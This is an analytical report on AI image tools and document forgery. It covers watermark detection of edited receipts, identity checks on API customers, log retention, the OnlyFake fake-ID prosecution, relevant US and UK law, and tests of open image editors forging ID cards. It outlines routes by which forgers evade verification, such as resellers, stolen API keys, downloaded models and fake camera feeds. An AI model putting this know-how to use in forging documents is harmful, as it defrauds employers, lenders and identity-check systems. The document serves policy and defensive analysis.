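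Attackers can exploit this confusion. Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026) describes a scenario from the Microsoft study in which an attacker makes a small AI edit to a genuine photo and attaches credentials that accurately disclose it, so that viewers doubt the whole picture. An employee who uses AI to make a genuine receipt more legible can accidentally raise the same doubt about her own expense claim.

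A receipt made entirely by AI isn't always dishonest either. Some employees in Emburse's survey were replacing a lost one. Many companies forbid this, but the meal may have happened. The survey also found that 40% had used AI tools that their employer paid for, according to PYMNTS. In those cases the employer may be able to look up the request in its own account, which would settle whether the receipt was dishonest. The mark alone can't show that.

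The EU's Code lets a detector show which part of a picture AI changed, which would help here. The provider has the employee's original photo, her instruction and the result, so it could compare the two pictures and record that the edit changed the total. Young and colleagues recommend that checking services show where an edit occurred and, where possible, a small copy of the original. The record would not need to name the user, though a copy of an original payslip would contain private information.

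This detail belongs in the manifest. A screenshot removes the manifest, but the watermark could be used to recover it. SynthID-O can hold 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel image, which is ample for a reference number. The provider would store the manifest under that number, so a detector that read the number could retrieve the manifest. Young and colleagues consider a watermark that recovers a securely signed manifest one of the most promising combinations.

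### Ten thousand receipts

An employer that checked every claim for AI marks today would mostly flag honest people. Suppose it receives 10,000 receipts, of which 50 are AI forgeries and 9,950 are accurate. Of the accurate ones, 200 were tidied with an AI editor. Among both the forgeries and the tidied receipts, 60% of the AI edits came from providers whose marks the employer can check, and 70% of those marks are still readable when the claim arrives. The detector wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked receipts.

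The 70% is slightly higher than the share Ali found, and the 0.1% is the setting in Google's test. The other figures are guesses, although AppZen's experience suggests that forgeries are rare.

Of the 50 forgeries, 30 come from providers that the employer can check. The employer flags the 21 of those that still have a readable mark and misses the other 29 forgeries. Of the 200 tidied receipts, 84 come from a provider the employer can check and still have a readable mark. The detector also wrongly flags about 10 of the remaining 9,866 accurate receipts, for a total of 94 flagged honest claims. Forgeries make up only 18% of the 115 flags.

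| Assumptions | Forgeries flagged | Forgeries missed | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 21 | 29 | 94 | 18% |
| Only 20% of the marks on forgeries survive | 6 | 44 | 94 | 6% |
| Every AI edit has a readable mark, with no false positives | 50 | 0 | 200 | 20% |
| As above, but the mark also shows where the edit fell | 21 | 29 | 10 | 68% |

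Perfect watermarks would catch every forgery in this example, but four of every five flagged claims would still be honest, because tidied receipts outnumber forged ones four to one. Showing which part of the image was edited protects honest staff far better, even with today's gaps in coverage. The figures in the last row hold only if the employer can then clear all 84 tidied receipts, leaving only the detector's errors.

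Using more detectors would catch forgeries from more tools, but it would also produce more false alarms. If the employer ran five companies' detectors on every receipt, each with a 0.1% error rate, it would wrongly flag about 50 unmarked receipts instead of 10.

An employer that rejected every flagged claim would refuse 94 accurate claims to stop 21 forgeries, so asking for more evidence is a better response. At AppZen's average of about $100 for an AI-made fake, the 21 forgeries total $2,100, so checking all 115 flagged claims saves money if each check costs less than about $18. Comparing a claim with the company card statement usually costs much less. If only 20% of the marks on forgeries survive, the break-even cost falls to $6 per check.

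## Identity checks on API customers

Verifying API customers could link an image to a name, which a watermark does not do. OpenAI has required verification from some API customers since April 2025. The requirement covers image models but not most ChatGPT users.

### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI said it introduced "Verified Organization" status because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies, according to Gülen's *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (2025), which also links the move to suspicions that rivals were copying OpenAI's models. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, the consultancy Forrester thought OpenAI wanted to block malicious developers and tie each developer to a single organisation. None of these reasons concerns forged documents. But OpenAI soon required verification for gpt-image-1,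 its first GPT image model in the API, as well as for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, according to the developer-forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement*.

According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, customers may now face an identity check, a business check or both. The identity check requires an original, physical, unexpired government ID from a supported country, photographed with the customer's own device, and sometimes a selfie. For the business check, OpenAI asks for the organisation's legal name, registered address and official documents, and may ask for a tax or registration number. It may compare these with public registers. A person can verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts may lead to blocked access. Originally, one ID could verify a new organisation every 90 days.

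Developers on OpenAI's forum identified Persona as the outside firm that ran the checks. One example is *The broken OpenAI Persona Identity Verification*, a complaint from the time of GPT-5. OpenAI does not name a contractor on its current help page.

OpenAI's guide warns developers that they "may need" to verify before using its GPT Image models, which include Images 2.5. Even a paying developer on the highest usage tier, posting as stephanie6 in *Gpt image 2 not working with my account*, was told to verify before using gpt-image-2. The developer had already done so, and gpt-image-1.5 still worked. The fault later cleared. Customers who fail the check keep their existing access, so a forger with an older image model can keep using it and loses only the newer and probably better editors.

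### Google, xAI, Black Forest Labs and resellers

OpenAI's competitors required less identification from API customers. When Google opened Nano Banana to developers in 2025, it required a Google account with billing enabled but not a passport. xAI and Black Forest Labs sold API access that year to customers who registered and bought credits. Investigators can get a name from a payment card, but it will be the wrong name if the card was stolen. Black Forest Labs also publishes the weights of some Flux models, which people can run on their own computers without an account that could be checked.

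If those terms still hold, a forger whom OpenAI rejects can buy access to a comparable editor elsewhere the same day. One developer in the forum thread *New GPT Image Model in the API* argued that the checks were also pushing honest customers towards rivals and open-source models.

Resellers complicate the comparison because OpenAI verifies the reseller, not the reseller's customers. Resellers have needed approval since November, but this does not require them to check customers' passports. Some resellers pass on a code for each end user. With Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, a developer can send this code to providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which can then act against a single abuser. The code is designed not to reveal that person's identity.

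### Making a ban last

A developer who has given OpenAI a passport and a face scan has a reason to hesitate before altering payslips in bulk. The check has no effect on an employee who alters a dinner receipt in ChatGPT or a retouching app, because she never reaches the page that asks for ID. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says only that the company "occasionally" asks its users for identity documents.

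Verification should matter more after a forger has been caught, because closing an account achieves little if the owner can open another with a new email address. If each person can verify only one organisation, a banned forger needs another person's face and ID. These can be bought, and a commenter in *To verify an organization account appears to be as good as impossible* pointed out that anyone can get someone else to verify for them.

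How much this hurts the forger depends on how quickly OpenAI notices. The extra cost of each forgery is

cost of a new verified account ÷ number of forgeries made before the provider closes it

Suppose a forger pays a stranger $100 to verify an account. If OpenAI closes the account after 100 forgeries, verification has added $1 to the cost of each. If OpenAI closes it after five, verification has added $20 to the cost of each, a fifth of the $100 that an AI-made receipt in AppZen's data is worth. An extra $20 would still be trivial to somebody using a false payslip to get a $20,000 car loan.

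An identity check does little to prevent document fraud unless the provider also monitors accounts for forgery. The Atlantic's experience with ChatGPT showed no sign that OpenAI does this.

### Thirty days to trace an image

To trace a forged picture to an account holder, police would need a mark or fingerprint that identifies the provider, a record linking the picture to an account, and a legal order for the account holder's details. The record is the least reliable of the three.

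By default, OpenAI keeps logs of image generations and edits for up to 30 days to look for abuse. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. Google kept Gemini API prompts and outputs for 55 days in 2025, and xAI kept API requests for 30 days.

Fraud often takes more than 30 days to surface. Suppose an applicant edits a payslip on 1 March, a lender pays out a car loan on 15 March and the borrower misses the first payment on 15 April. OpenAI may have deleted its log by 31 March, two weeks before the lender had any reason to suspect fraud. American law lets investigators require many online services to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a court order, but this covers only records that still exist.

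OpenAI offers approved API customers "Zero Data Retention", under which it discards prompts and outputs after processing a request. Its current image models are compatible with this option, so some logs never contain the images. OpenAI still keeps suspected child sexual abuse material for review, but it makes no such exception for suspected forged passports. Account and usage records are separate, so OpenAI might still be able to show that a customer was using the service at a certain time, but not what the customer asked for.

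In August OpenAI previewed a system to find patterns of misuse without ending its promise of zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that examines related requests together while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. The system might catch a customer who asks for 50 payslips, if OpenAI chose to look for that, but investigators would have to get the payslips from the customer. Anthropic instead requires business customers to accept 30 days of retention for two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

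Even a complete log identifies only OpenAI's direct customer, which may be the maker of a retouching app. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance*, a page on child sexual abuse material, explains that the maker can attach a stable code for each user to image requests. The maker should create the code by hashing the user's email address or username, so that OpenAI can't easily recover the original. OpenAI can then report the code to the maker, who can match it to a person. But the codes are optional, according to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, and an app that lets people try it without logging in can send a code for the browsing session instead.

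| Route to OpenAI's model | What OpenAI could link to the picture | Who could name the forger |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A consumer account, perhaps with a payment card | OpenAI, if the details are genuine |
| The forger's own API account | An organisation, verified if the model requires it | OpenAI |
| A retouching app | The app maker's account, and a user code if the maker sends one | The app maker, if users log in |
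| A reseller | The reseller's account, and perhaps a user code | The reseller or its customer |
| An API customer with Zero Data Retention | Account and usage records, but no picture | The customer, if it kept its own records |

A provider could make tracing much easier without keeping anyone's pictures. California already requires the hidden mark to include a unique identifier where feasible. The provider could keep a list that pairs each identifier with an account number, and still delete the picture and the prompt after 30 days as it does now. At 100 bytes per entry and 4 billion images a week, the list would grow by about 21 terabytes a year, a negligible amount for a company of OpenAI's size.

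It is harder to decide whether a company should keep a year's record of who made every picture. Given the European Commission's advice on creators' data, the record would have to be kept out of the detector, and it should be accessible only by court order. A shorter period would reduce the risk. Six months would have covered the car loan, and it is the minimum time Chinese services must keep records of unlabelled pictures.

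### The American rule on cloud customers

The American government has proposed requiring companies that rent out computing power to check their customers' identities, but not companies that sell image editing. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is a draft rule for providers of "infrastructure as a service", which means rented servers, storage and networks. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published it that January to implement two presidential orders, one signed by Donald Trump on the last day of his first term and one by Joe Biden.

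The draft would have required providers to run a Customer Identification Program, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) compared to those banks have long had. It would have covered foreign customers and their foreign owners, including anybody holding 25% or more, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. Resellers, including foreign ones, would have had the same duty. This made the draft better designed than OpenAI's scheme in one respect, because a bad customer could not have avoided the check by buying through a reseller.

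Internet companies disliked the draft. The trade group i2Coalition (2024) told the department that the draft had "fatal flaws" and would harm people who value the privacy of their personal data. The law firm Crowell (2024) worried that American providers would lose business.

The rule does not seem to have taken effect. It was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Trump had revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but not his own. In January 2026, members of the House drafted a bill, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies*, that would order the Commerce Department to impose such checks, which suggests the checks did not already exist.

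Other proposals also concern China's access to computing power. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues for customer checks in the cloud because Chinese entities had used restricted chips there undetected. The Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House in January 2026, would extend export controls to chips used over the internet and, as Freshfields explains, would leave the details to later regulations. The Commerce Department acted without waiting for Congress, through an interim rule in force since 19 November. Data centres abroad may now need American licences for their advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing to companies with Chinese parents, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To comply, a data centre will have to find out who owns its customers.

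None of this would apply to the employee, the retouching app or a gang that buys edited payslips through an API. The 2024 draft covered services that let customers run software of their own choosing on the provider's machines, whereas an API customer sends a picture to a model that the provider runs. The draft would have covered a foreign forger who rented an American server to run an open-weight model. But editing a receipt takes far less computing power than training a large model, so that forger could use a good home computer instead.

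### China checks the user

China has gone further than the United States and requires identity checks on users in general. Its rules on "deep synthesis", which cover AI image generation and editing, took effect in January 2023. A provider must verify each user's identity by a mobile phone number, an identity card number, a business registration number or the national online identity service. It may not offer publishing features to users it has not verified. Because Chinese phone companies register SIM cards to named people, police can usually trace a person from a phone number alone.

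Such a system would give an investigator a name for the employee with the dinner receipt, which OpenAI's organisation check would not, but the name may be someone else's. Since 2020, Chinese police have run a national campaign against people who sell fraudsters SIM cards and bank accounts registered in their own names. A SIM card seller can just as easily supply a phone number for an image-editing account.

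### One business or half a billion people

An identity-check duty limited to API customers would mainly affect businesses and developers. Many already have a company registration, a tax number and a contract, so checking them costs little. They can also send thousands of requests an hour, so the checks would cover the accounts that could do the most damage. Extending the duty to every ChatGPT user would mean checking hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of whom are honest.

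Checking 500 million people would require some company to hold or process 500 million identity documents, which is a bigger problem than the time involved. A breach that exposed one customer in a thousand would affect 500,000 people. One developer in *New GPT Image Model in the API* passed OpenAI's check in under a minute, and at a minute each, 500 million people would spend a one-time total of about 8.3 million hours. In return, employers would have a better chance of tracing small receipts to staff whose names are already on the claims.

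American lawmakers have so far treated identity and age separately. California's September 2026 laws extend age checks to AI chatbots, as McConvey (2026) reports in *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. A service can check somebody's age without learning their name, so these laws may not help trace users. They could make consumers more used to proving something about themselves before opening a chatbot. A federal bill more directly related to fraud, listed in the law firm Steptoe's August tracker (2026), would require procedures for verifying advertisers' identities. Like OpenAI's organisation check, it targets customers who can reach many victims from one account.

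### What banks get for their money

Banks have had to identify customers for decades, and public estimates suggest the results are poor. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize or freeze probably about 0.2% of the criminal proceeds laundered through the financial system. Financial crime researcher Ronald Pol concluded in a 2020 article that the whole anti-money-laundering regime affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover.

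These estimates count money the authorities caught and leave out crimes people abandoned because a bank asked for a passport. They also cover the whole system, including payment monitoring and banks' reports to the police. The percentages are rough because nobody knows the total amount of criminal money well. Even so, they make it hard to believe that collecting identity documents stops most determined criminals.

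In a field experiment, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients identify those clients, as international standards require. They sent more than 7,000 emails to such firms in over 180 countries, posing as customers who wanted an untraceable company. Almost half of the replies included no request for proper identification, and 22% included no request for any identification. Firms in well-known tax havens complied more often than firms in rich countries.

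That experiment is the better guide for image models because a forger would look for a seller that doesn't check identity. If OpenAI verifies its customers but one reseller in five does not, the forger would use one of those resellers. A regulator could test a verification duty the same way, by posing as a customer with no documents and asking each provider and reseller for access to an image editor. It would learn more from this than from counting the passports a provider has on file.

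Checking customers costs AI companies less than it costs banks. A bank must keep checking for as long as the customer has an account, and its staff must investigate odd payments, whereas OpenAI's duty is mostly a single automated check. But a bank sees money arrive and leave, so it can recognise a suspicious transaction and sometimes freeze it. An image provider sees an instruction to change a number, and would rarely hear that anyone had lost money.

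### Passports in somebody else's database

The organisation check asks developers to give a passport, and sometimes a picture of their face, to a company they didn't choose. A developer in the *OpenAI Non-Announcement* thread worried about what would happen to this data if the contractor went bankrupt or was hacked. That fear is reasonable. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that an attacker had broken into an outside contractor and might have obtained the ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal decisions about their age.

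Leaks like this also help document forgers, because a stolen passport scan gives them a genuine page to edit. Requiring identity checks to reduce forgery could therefore supply forgers with material.

A provider can reduce this risk by deleting the images as soon as the check is finished. To answer a court order, it needs the customer's name and a record that the check succeeded, but not a copy of the passport. Keeping a scrambled version of the document number would let it notice if a banned customer tried again. Any law that requires verification should also require this deletion, because a company that fears an audit will tend to keep everything.

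Some honest customers fail identity checks, more often because of an expired card, a document from an unsupported country or a bad camera than because they have no ID. The World Bank estimates that more than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, but few of them are likely to buy API access. OpenAI won't manually override a result or give further details about a decision. One developer, posting as ryanlldridge, submitted a picture of an ID on a screen and couldn't try again after learning of the mistake. A legal duty to check identity would need to include an appeal and another way to qualify, such as a business registration or a video call.

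### Checking a passport with a camera

The hardest objection to answer is that these checks rely on pictures of documents, which image models are good at forging. A forger could use one company's model to change the name on a passport scan, then use the scan to verify an account with another company. Customers of OnlyFake, a website that sold AI-made pictures of identity documents, used the pictures to pass similar checks elsewhere.

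To prevent this, OpenAI refuses scans, screenshots and photocopies, and it may compare the portrait with a selfie. A forger would have to print a convincing card and photograph it, or feed a false picture into the phone as if it came from the camera. That takes more skill than uploading a file. An organised gang could manage it, but any selfie would also have to match the forged portrait.

Reading a passport's chip is a much better check than photographing the passport. Most modern passports have a chip that holds the owner's name, date of birth and portrait, along with a digital signature from the issuing country. A phone held against the passport can read this data, and software can check the signature against that country's published certificate. If a forger changes even one letter of the name on the chip, the check fails, however well an image model has redrawn the printed page. A forger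 might still copy all the chip's data unaltered, so many passport chips also hold a secret key that can't be read out, and the phone can test whether the key is present. The provider then compares the customer's selfie with the portrait from the chip.

This check doesn't cover everyone, because ordinary American driving licences have no such chip. Digital identity wallets could fill part of the gap. EU law requires every member state to offer its citizens one by the end of 2026. A wallet sends a credential signed by the issuer, and its owner can choose to share only some details, such as a name without an address. The provider receives no passport image that could leak.

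OpenAI currently rejects mobile driving licences and digital identity cards, along with screenshots and photocopies. This makes sense for a system based on photographs, since a picture of a phone screen proves almost nothing, but a system that read the signed credential directly would have little reason to reject them. If a government required identity checks on API customers, it should require providers to accept a document's chip or a digital wallet from anybody who has one, and to use photographs only for those who don't.

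Even a perfect check identifies only the person who opened the account. API customers send requests with a secret key, a string of characters that works for anyone who copies it. A forger who steals a software company's key can make fake payslips under that company's verified name, which would lead the police to the company instead of the forger.

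## OnlyFake and the forgers who need no large provider

A forger who fails an identity check, or wants to avoid one, can buy a finished image from a specialist. From about 2021 to 2024, the website OnlyFake sold images of false passports, driving licences and Social Security cards, typically for $15 each. Its Ukrainian owner, Yuriy Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in New York in February 2026. Prosecutors could show that he knew what he was selling and who was buying it, which they could seldom show about a company that sells general image editing.

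### From Photoshop to an automated shop

Nazarenko began by altering scans of real passports by hand in Photoshop at his grandfather's flat, according to *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026), a profile based on interviews, court records and Cox's earlier reporting. He inserted a new portrait, rewrote the machine-readable lines and copied the quirks of each type of passport. One good document could take a week. Templates made the work faster, and he then built a website that filled them in with customers' details. He later added generative AI. To collect templates, he offered money on Telegram for high-quality scans of identity documents, mostly American ones, according to *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language summary of the profile.

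OnlyFake's customers could order licences for all fifty American states, US passports and Social Security cards, and passports of about 56 other countries, according to *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. They could choose whether the document looked like a flat scan or a phone photo taken on a table. They paid in cryptocurrency and could buy up to 1,000 images at once. A buyer picked a document from a menu, typed a name and address, uploaded a portrait and had the result in under a minute, according to *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs* on the fraud-industry blog Frank on Fraud.

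Prosecutors put the output at 10,000 images or more, and Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million as the proceeds. But at $15 each, 10,000 images would bring in only $150,000, and $1.2 million would take 80,000 images, or more with bulk discounts. The 10,000 is probably a minimum that prosecutors were sure of, although a rise in the price of cryptocurrency might explain part of the gap. OnlyFake's claim that it could generate 20,000 documents a day is best read as advertising, since at that rate it would have reached the prosecutors' total in half a day.

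404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* made the site widely known in February 2024. Its reporter used one of the site's images to pass the identity check at the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. 404 Media reported that OnlyFake went offline soon afterwards. The site must have returned, because undercover FBI agents bought five documents from it that May and June. Nazarenko had been cashing out his cryptocurrency through an exchange account in his own name. Romania extradited him in September 2025.

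He pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy, which carries up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors dropped the other six counts, according to *Украинский мошенник попросил суд в США выслать его в Молдавию или Румынию* (2026), a report based on court records by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости. In June the judge sentenced him to the year he had already spent in jail, which she called sufficient punishment, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. Immigration officers held him for about two more months before deporting him.

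### How much of the forgery was AI

The core of OnlyFake seems to have been automated template filling, although the service advertised "neural networks" and most headlines about it mention AI. By Cox's account, the website already filled in templates automatically before Nazarenko added AI. Antipov reports that the neural networks supplied faces and backgrounds. The document's layout came from a template.

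Vinogradov had proposed much the same explanation in January 2026, a month before the guilty plea, after comparing public samples from OnlyFake and similar services. He thought AI might provide the portrait, the signature and the blending with a background, while traditional editing did the rest. He had better evidence for a rival site, VerifTools, whose samples reused a fixed set of templates and a few backgrounds and had traces of ordinary editing software in their metadata. Prosecutors did not mention AI when they announced Nazarenko's plea, although РИА Новости reports that American investigators said OnlyFake used it.

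Nobody has said publicly which models Nazarenko used, whether he downloaded them or paid for access, or how many of the images contain anything a model made. *An AI Fraud Kingpin's Confessions* (Cox, 2026) reports that he destroyed his laptop and emails after the 2024 article, so some of the evidence may no longer exist. If he ran downloaded models, no provider could have refused him. If he paid for an API, a provider would have seen requests for a neutral face on a plain background, or for a photo of a sofa. Those are ordinary requests, and a filter that blocked them would also block legitimate customers.

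### What the American statute punishes

The main American law on forged identity documents is section 1028 of title 18 of the US Code. It covers documents, such as passports and driving licences, that are of a kind commonly accepted as identification and that appear to come from a government, including a foreign one. It doesn't cover payslips or restaurant receipts, so a prosecutor would have to charge someone who forged a payslip with a general offence such as wire fraud.

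Two of the section's several offences matter most to anyone who supplies forgeries or tools. The first applies to a person who knowingly, and without lawful authority, produces a false identification document. "Produce" includes altering a genuine one. The maker must know what he is making, but he need not intend to deceive anybody. OnlyFake's menu offered only identity documents, so Nazarenko could hardly have argued that he didn't know.

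The other applies to "document-making implements", which include templates, computer files and software, but only those "specifically configured or primarily used" to make identification documents. The supplier must also intend for someone to use the implement to make a false one. OnlyFake's generator fits the definition closely. ChatGPT and the Flux models don't, because identity documents are a tiny fraction of their output and their developers don't want them used for forgery.

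The offence of producing false documents is the more awkward one for a large provider, since its model produces the passport image when a user gets past the filters. The company escapes liability because no employee knows about the image. If a classifier labels an output as a realistic passport and the system delivers it anyway, a prosecutor might argue that the company knew, and a defence lawyer would reply that a label in a log is not knowledge. The prosecutor's argument would be stronger if staff had read the logs and decided not to change the setting.

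Prosecutors described the charges against Nazarenko as among the first ever for digital fake identification documents. He pleaded guilty, so no jury or appeal court had to decide whether a picture of a passport counts as a document, and the case doesn't settle how courts would read the statute if a defendant contested it. The statute does mention transferring documents electronically and placing them online, which supports the prosecutors' reading.

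A different online marketplace sold ID templates for buyers to complete. Federal prosecutors charged Zahid Hasan, of Dhaka, with six counts of transferring false identification documents and seized three of the marketplace's web domains, according to *Man Charged with Operating Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Montana Driver’s Licenses* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Montana). Buyers still have to add a name and a face, which an AI editor can do, so an AI provider is sometimes the second supplier in the chain. Its filters may then have to recognize a blank template, even if they were designed to detect someone else's passport.

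### What the British offence adds

Britain's Fraud Act 2006 covers more kinds of document. Section 7, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply an article knowing that it is designed or adapted for use in fraud, or intending it to be used to commit or assist fraud. The maximum sentence is ten years. The government's explanatory notes give the example of a person who makes devices that cause electricity meters to malfunction.

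"Article" includes programs and data held in electronic form, so the altered photo of the $48 receipt can be an article for use in fraud, just as a false passport can. If the employee's colleague edits receipts for the whole office, knowing that they are for expense claims, the colleague commits the offence, but the company whose model the colleague used does not, because it doesn't know about the claims.

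British prosecutors have used the offence against online services. Tejay Fletcher, who ran iSpoof, a website that let callers display a bank's phone number, pleaded guilty to making or supplying articles for use in fraud, along with other offences, and was sentenced in 2023 to 13 years and 4 months. Like Nazarenko, he ran a business that had honest uses in theory but whose main attraction was its use in crime.

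A separate British law, the Serious Crime Act 2007, could reach further. It punishes someone who does an act capable of assisting crimes while believing that one or more of them will be committed and that the act will help. Any large provider believes that some customers commit fraud. But the Act provides a defence for people who acted reasonably in the circumstances. A company that runs filters and closes accounts would have a strong claim to that defence, stronger than that of a company that does neither.

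### Helping a crime, after *Twitter v. Taamneh*

American law also punishes aiding and abetting, which means helping with someone else's crime. A prosecutor would have to use this doctrine to hold a provider responsible for a forged payslip, because the payslip falls outside section 1028. The prosecutor must show that the provider took some step to further the crime and meant it to succeed.

The Supreme Court considered how this applies to technology companies in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in the Islamic State's 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies knew the group was using their services to recruit and raise money and did too little to remove it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. The justices asked whether the companies had consciously and culpably taken part in the attack to help it succeed,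 and found only that they had offered the group the same services as everybody else and failed to stop it from using them.

*Taamneh* was a civil case under an anti-terrorism law, but the justices drew their test partly from criminal cases. They used the same reasoning in 2025 in Mexico's lawsuit against American gun manufacturers. Mexico argued that the makers knew some dealers were selling to traffickers and kept supplying those dealers. The Court, again unanimously, held that this kind of indifference to misuse did not amount to aiding and abetting.

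An image provider is in a stronger position than either set of defendants in one respect, because its filters are meant to prevent forgery, which makes it hard to argue that the provider wants it. Its position is weaker in another respect, because its model makes the forgery, whereas Twitter only carried what its users wrote. That difference may matter a good deal when a victim sues, but it matters less for a criminal charge, since the prosecutor would still have to prove intent.

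| Offence | State of mind a prosecutor must prove | OnlyFake | A general-purpose provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: producing a false identity document | Knowing that one is making it without authority | Every product was one | Staff don't know about individual pictures |
| US: supplying a document-making implement | Intending its use for false identity documents | The generator had no other use | The tool falls outside the definition |
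| UK: supplying articles for use in fraud | Knowing of the article's fraudulent design, or intending fraud | Staff advised on passing checks | Rarely either |
| US: aiding and abetting | Meaning the crime to succeed | Strong evidence | Indifference is not enough |

The evidence on Nazarenko's state of mind came from OnlyFake's dealings with customers rather than from its software. According to Frank on Fraud's account of the indictment, a customer-service worker gave an undercover agent tips on using the fakes to get past exchanges' identity checks. Prosecutors also alleged that Nazarenko knew people were buying in bulk on forums that criminals commonly used. OnlyFake had a disclaimer that its images were only for use "as a joke for friends", but this did not persuade prosecutors. A usage policy is some evidence that a company doesn't want fraud, but only if the company acts in line with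 it.

### When repeated warnings might change the answer

Two Supreme Court cases distinguish selling to criminals from conspiring with them. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Court held that people who sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers did not join the distillers' conspiracy merely because they knew what the goods were for. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a wholesaler that sold morphine by post. One small-town doctor was buying many times what any ordinary practice could use, and the federal narcotics bureau had warned the company that convicted doctors were buying from it. The Court could infer intent from the combination of the volume, the warning and the dangerous nature of the goods.

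Image editing is much closer to sugar, an ordinary good, than to morphine, a restricted one, and most warnings about it are general. When AI or Not told 14 vendors that their models would draw identity documents, the warning identified a weakness in the models but no particular crime or customer. Under *Taamneh*, even many such warnings would probably not increase a provider's liability.

A provider that has received a specific warning is in a different position. Suppose a car lender sends a provider 30 false payslips that all came from one account, with evidence of the loans they were used to obtain, and the provider keeps the account open because it spends $5,000 a month. If the account is still open after a second and third letter, a prosecutor could compare the provider with the morphine wholesaler. The comparison would be stronger for a small app that runs on the provider's model, advertises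 that it can "fix" any document, and earns most of its income from people who alter payslips.

According to Antipov, Nazarenko received such a warning in February 2024, when a group of UN experts wrote to OnlyFake that North Korean IT workers had used its documents to register under false names on freelance marketplaces, social networks and payment systems. Nazarenko refused to hand over the information the experts asked for. The FBI made its purchases three months later, so the shop was still selling after its owner knew how at least one group of customers was using its documents.

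Almost no large provider is likely to get such a letter, because a lender rarely knows which company's tool made a payslip, and even more rarely which account. Better marks and longer-lasting records would change that, but if knowledge is what exposes a company to prosecution, a cautious lawyer may then advise it not to look for forgeries. American courts treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, but only where the defendant believed that a fact was highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it. A company that never set up a team to look for forged payslips would usually not meet that test.

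A regulator could, without waiting for a crime, require a provider to maintain an address for fraud reports, examine the accounts that a bank or police force identifies, and act on confirmed cases within a fixed time. The provider would then be accountable for ignoring a report, whatever its intent.

### How good the downloadable editors are

Even if large providers did all this perfectly, a forger could still download a model. Alibaba released the first Qwen-Image model in August 2025. It has 20 billion parameters and renders English and Chinese text unusually well. Alibaba released an editing version the same month and promoted its ability to add, delete or change text in a picture while keeping the original font, size and style, which is what a forger needs to alter a receipt. Black Forest Labs had released the weights of FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], a 12-billion-parameter editor, in June 2025,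 and released the larger FLUX.2 [dev] in November.

An amateur with a good gaming computer can run these models. A model with 20 billion parameters takes up about 40 gigabytes at the usual precision of two bytes per parameter, but users can compress it to about 10 gigabytes, or half a byte per parameter, with some loss of quality. Installing it still takes an evening and some patience, and the user must own or rent a suitable graphics card.

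The licences' written terms differ widely. Alibaba published the 2025 Qwen-Image models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software and contains no rule against fraud. Black Forest Labs restricts Kontext [dev] to non-commercial use, forbids unlawful uses, and requires people who run it to filter or review what it produces. The company also filtered sexual material out of its training data and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that fights child abuse images, but neither step reduces the model's ability to forge payslips.

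The difference in licences doesn't matter to a forger at home, because somebody prepared to defraud a lender will not worry about breaching a software licence. Black Forest Labs can close an API account but can't take back a downloaded model. The terms have more effect on businesses that host the model for others, since they can be traced and have something to lose. Watermarks are also hard to enforce in software that people run themselves. Users of the first Stable Diffusion release in 2022 could remove its invisible watermark by disabling one line of code.

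### What Vinogradov's experiments found

Vinogradov tested open models such as Qwen-Edit, FLUX.2 [dev] and FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], along with Google's hosted Nano Banana Pro, on the steps a document forger would need. He ran them as an ordinary user would, without extra training, and judged the results as a document examiner would.

The models produced garbled letters, malformed hands and cards that looked too clean when they had to draw a document from scratch. Several put a bear on every Californian driving licence. He then supplied a clean template and had ten models place it on a table or in someone's hand, the effect OnlyFake sold. They smoothed out the fine security patterns, distorted small letters and sometimes got the size of the card wrong.

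Replacing the portrait damaged other parts of the document. Even when a mask limited the edit, the models flattened background patterns behind the face and made tiny print unreadable. Portraits on genuine documents are often laser-engraved or inkjet-printed, but the models' imitations had an even, digital grain. When he asked for a few lines of new text, the fonts, sizes and spacing often didn't match, and some models damaged the genuine text nearby.

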